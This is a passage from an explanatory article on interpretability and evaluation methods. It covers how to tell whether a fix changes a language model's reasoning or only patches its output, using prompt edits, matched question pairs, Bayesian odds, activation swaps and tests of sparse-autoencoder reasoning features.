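An edit can also change how a task looks without changing the task itself. Karvonen and colleagues describe a case in which Gemma-3-27B had to explain code containing a function with two inputs named "max" and "min". The function picks a random number from 0 up to one less than the first input and then adds the second, so the inputs 10 and 2 give results from 2 to 11. Gemma got the range wrong in 26 of 30 responses, typically giving 2 to 9, as the names suggest. When the researchers renamed the inputs "a" and "b", it made the mistake in only one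 of 30. Only the names had changed, so the model had evidently been relying on them.

A developer can test a prompt rule by deleting it, and should also test it in the longest prompt the product will use, since Jo's rule mostly stopped working in a long prompt. A training fix has no text to delete, but the developer can test it by putting the question in the middle of a long document, or by trying the pruning and retraining that revealed wrappers in small models. A fix that fails under these conditions isn't necessarily a patch, because distractions also lower people's accuracy, but it is less useful than its first test suggested.

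Retesting the model on the old questions shows whether a fix has replaced one mistake with another. The developer should also give the same questions to the model from before the fix, because otherwise an ability the model already had will look like part of the improvement.

### How much twenty answers can show

To illustrate how strong this kind of evidence can be, suppose the developer writes 20 matched pairs of questions and tosses a coin to choose one question from each. If the fix changed the mechanism, the developer expects the model to get 90% right, allowing for some mistakes. If the fix only patched the model to always say "drive", the developer expects 50%, because driving is the right answer to only one question in each pair.

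Suppose the model gets 18 of the 20 right. The probability of any particular series of 18 right answers and two wrong ones is:

- 0.9¹⁸ × 0.1² ≈ 0.001501 if the mechanism changed
- 0.5²⁰ ≈ 0.0000009537 if the fix is a patch

The result favours a changed mechanism by about 1,570 to 1, the ratio of the first number to the second. The number of possible orders of right and wrong answers is the same under both hypotheses, so it cancels out of this ratio.

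Multiplying odds gives the same result more quickly. Each right answer multiplies the odds of a changed mechanism by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, and each wrong answer by 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. With 10 right and 10 wrong, this gives 1.8¹⁰ × 0.2¹⁰ ≈ 0.0000366, or about 27,000 to 1 in favour of the patch.

| Right answers out of 20 | What the result favours |
|---|---|
| 18 | Changed mechanism, by about 1,570 to 1 |
| 15 | Changed mechanism, by about 2 to 1 |
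| 14 | Patch, by about 4 to 1 |
| 10 | Patch, by about 27,000 to 1 |

A score of 14 out of 20 fits a patched output better than a changed mechanism, but it fits neither well. A model with a changed mechanism that is right 90% of the time would have only about a 1% chance of scoring 14 or lower. A patched model that is right half the time would have only about a 6% chance of scoring 14 or higher. With a result like this, the developer should suspect that both hypotheses are wrong.

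The final odds also depend on what someone believed before the test. A sceptic who thought a patch was ten times as likely as a changed mechanism should, after 18 right answers, think the changed mechanism is about 157 times as likely as a patch.

The calculation assumes that the 20 answers are independent. If the developer wrote only 10 questions and asked each in two wordings, and the model always answered both wordings alike, then 18 right answers would amount to nine out of 10, and the odds would fall to 1.8⁹ × 0.2, or about 40 to 1. Jo's test is the extreme case because it asked one question 20 times.

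A third hypothesis is that the model has learned to say "drive" whenever an errand involves a part of the car. If this shortcut gets 80% of the developer's questions right, 18 correct answers favour the changed mechanism over the shortcut by only (0.9/0.8)¹⁸ × (0.1/0.2)², or about 2 to 1. The 1,570 to 1 figure applies only to the comparison with a model that always says "drive". To rule out the shortcut, the developer needs questions on which it fails, such as one about someone who wants to buy a wiper blade and fit it at home.

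### Swapping a value between problems

A model's answers can distinguish between two possible methods only if the methods give different answers to the questions asked. Causal intervention can distinguish them even when the answers match. The researcher records an internal value while the model works on one problem, inserts it while the model works on another, and checks whether the answer changes as it should if the model uses the proposed method.

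The sums 256 + 142 = 398 and 256 + 147 = 403 form a matched pair. In the second sum, the units add up to 13, so a 1 carries into the tens column. If a researcher is right that certain activity in the model represents this carry, copying that activity from the second sum into the first should change the model's answer from 398 to 408. The units digit should stay 8, while the tens should become 5 + 4 + 1 = 10, leaving a 0 in the tens column and carrying a 1 into the hundreds.

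This prediction is demanding because 408 is the wrong answer to both sums. A swap that only copied the other problem's answer would give 403, and one that disturbed the model at random could give almost any number. The opposite swap, which removes the carry from the second sum, should give 393. Moving unrelated activity of the same size shouldn't produce either result. Dalton's attempts to flip carries in Olmo seldom passed a test like this.

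Brauer and colleagues used swaps to test whether DeepSeek V3 was computing over the dots. In one of their questions, the model has to add 93 to the age at which Mozart died (35 + 93 = 128). Suppose that in another it has to add 93 to the atomic number of tungsten (74 + 93 = 167). If the dots hold the fact the model looked up, moving the numbers stored at the dots from the tungsten question to the Mozart question should push the answer towards 167.

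Across 500 pairs of this kind, with 100 dots in each question, the other problem's answer rose from about 96th to about 11th in the model's ranking of possible answers. The model gave that answer in 13% of cases. On the systems of equations, the swap changed the model's answer in about 35% of cases but produced the other problem's answer in only 6%, so most changes led to some other wrong answer.

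The swaps are strong evidence that the dots carry information the model uses, but much weaker evidence that they carry all of it, since the model usually kept its own answer. In a further test on questions with two facts, the researchers moved only the dots where they could read one of the numbers to be added. This produced most of the effect, while moving the remaining dots produced almost none, so random disturbance is an unlikely explanation.

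### Limits of looking inside

Several methods can fit the result of the same intervention. In the carry example, the activity might mean "a carry enters the tens column" or only "add 1 to the hundreds digit". Either way, the answer to 256 + 142 should start with a 4 after the swap, so a researcher would have to check the tens digit to tell the two apart. The first meaning gives 408 and the second gives 498. But however many such tests a method passes, someone can usually think of another method that would also have passed them.

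A failed intervention is ambiguous too. The model may not use the proposed method, the researcher may have changed the wrong internal activity, or the model may have another way to reach the same answer. A swap can also put the model into a state that no real problem would produce, and its behaviour there may have little to do with how it normally works.

Researchers often identify "reasoning features" as He and colleagues did, by looking for activity that differs between step-by-step answers and direct ones. But step-by-step answers also use many more words like "wait" and "let", so these features may respond to the wording rather than the reasoning. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested this possibility in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*

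They set three conditions for a genuine reasoning feature. It had to be much more active on reasoning than on other text, stay inactive on other text that merely contained typical reasoning phrases, and stay active on reasoning that was reworded without changing its logic. For each combination of model, layer and dataset, they took the 100 features that best separated reasoning from ordinary web text. When they inserted a few of the words most associated with each feature into the ordinary text, between 45% and 90% of the features became noticeably more active.

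For 248 of the features that had passed this test, another AI model looked for text without reasoning that would activate the feature, and for rewordings of real reasoning that would stop activating it. None of the 248 met the conditions. Many responded to phrases such as "Let's break down" or to the formal tone of a textbook.

The conditions are strict because the AI model had up to ten rounds to find counterexamples, and a feature that tracked reasoning imperfectly would probably also fail. The features' activity also came from models reading short texts, not solving problems. Ma and colleagues say that reasoning may be spread over many features, which their tests of single features couldn't detect. He and colleagues also checked that their feature wasn't just tracking wording, but less thoroughly.

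The result matters for judging fixes because training on worked solutions changes a model's wording. If a "reasoning feature" becomes more active after such training, the model may only have learned to write "let's break this down". *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on models' internal workings, lists false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the risks of that research.

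### What outsiders can test on closed models

Anyone who can send questions to a closed model can follow most of the procedure. They can write down predictions, create new questions and matched pairs, and add or remove their own prompt rules. To check whether a new version has introduced errors, they can ask it the questions that the old version got right, if they kept the answers or the company still offers the old version. The API is better for this because it avoids the company's system prompt.

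Outsiders can't remove a training fix or swap a model's internal values. They also don't know what was in the training data, so they have to write questions after the model's release and keep them private. Companies often show only a summary of the chain of thought, so written reasoning is even weaker evidence for outsiders than for the companies.

Tests with edited prompts are cheap. Karvonen and colleagues had an AI agent investigate surprising behaviour by other models. The agent made 5 to 15 edits to each prompt, and the researchers measured how often the behaviour appeared before and after each edit. A complete investigation cost about one to two dollars. The models they investigated have public weights, but editing a prompt doesn't require access to the weights.

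They also asked Claude Opus 4.8 to predict which edits would change another model's behaviour, with and without tools for reading that model's internal activity. None of the three tools improved the predictions. The tools' output usually contained references to both the part of the prompt that the edit targeted and the behaviour, but almost never a claim that one caused the other. The researchers left out tools that change internal activity, because using them could come close to running the experiment instead of predicting its result. Swaps like the one that should turn 398 into 408 may therefore still reveal things that edited prompts can't, but only people who have the weights can make them.
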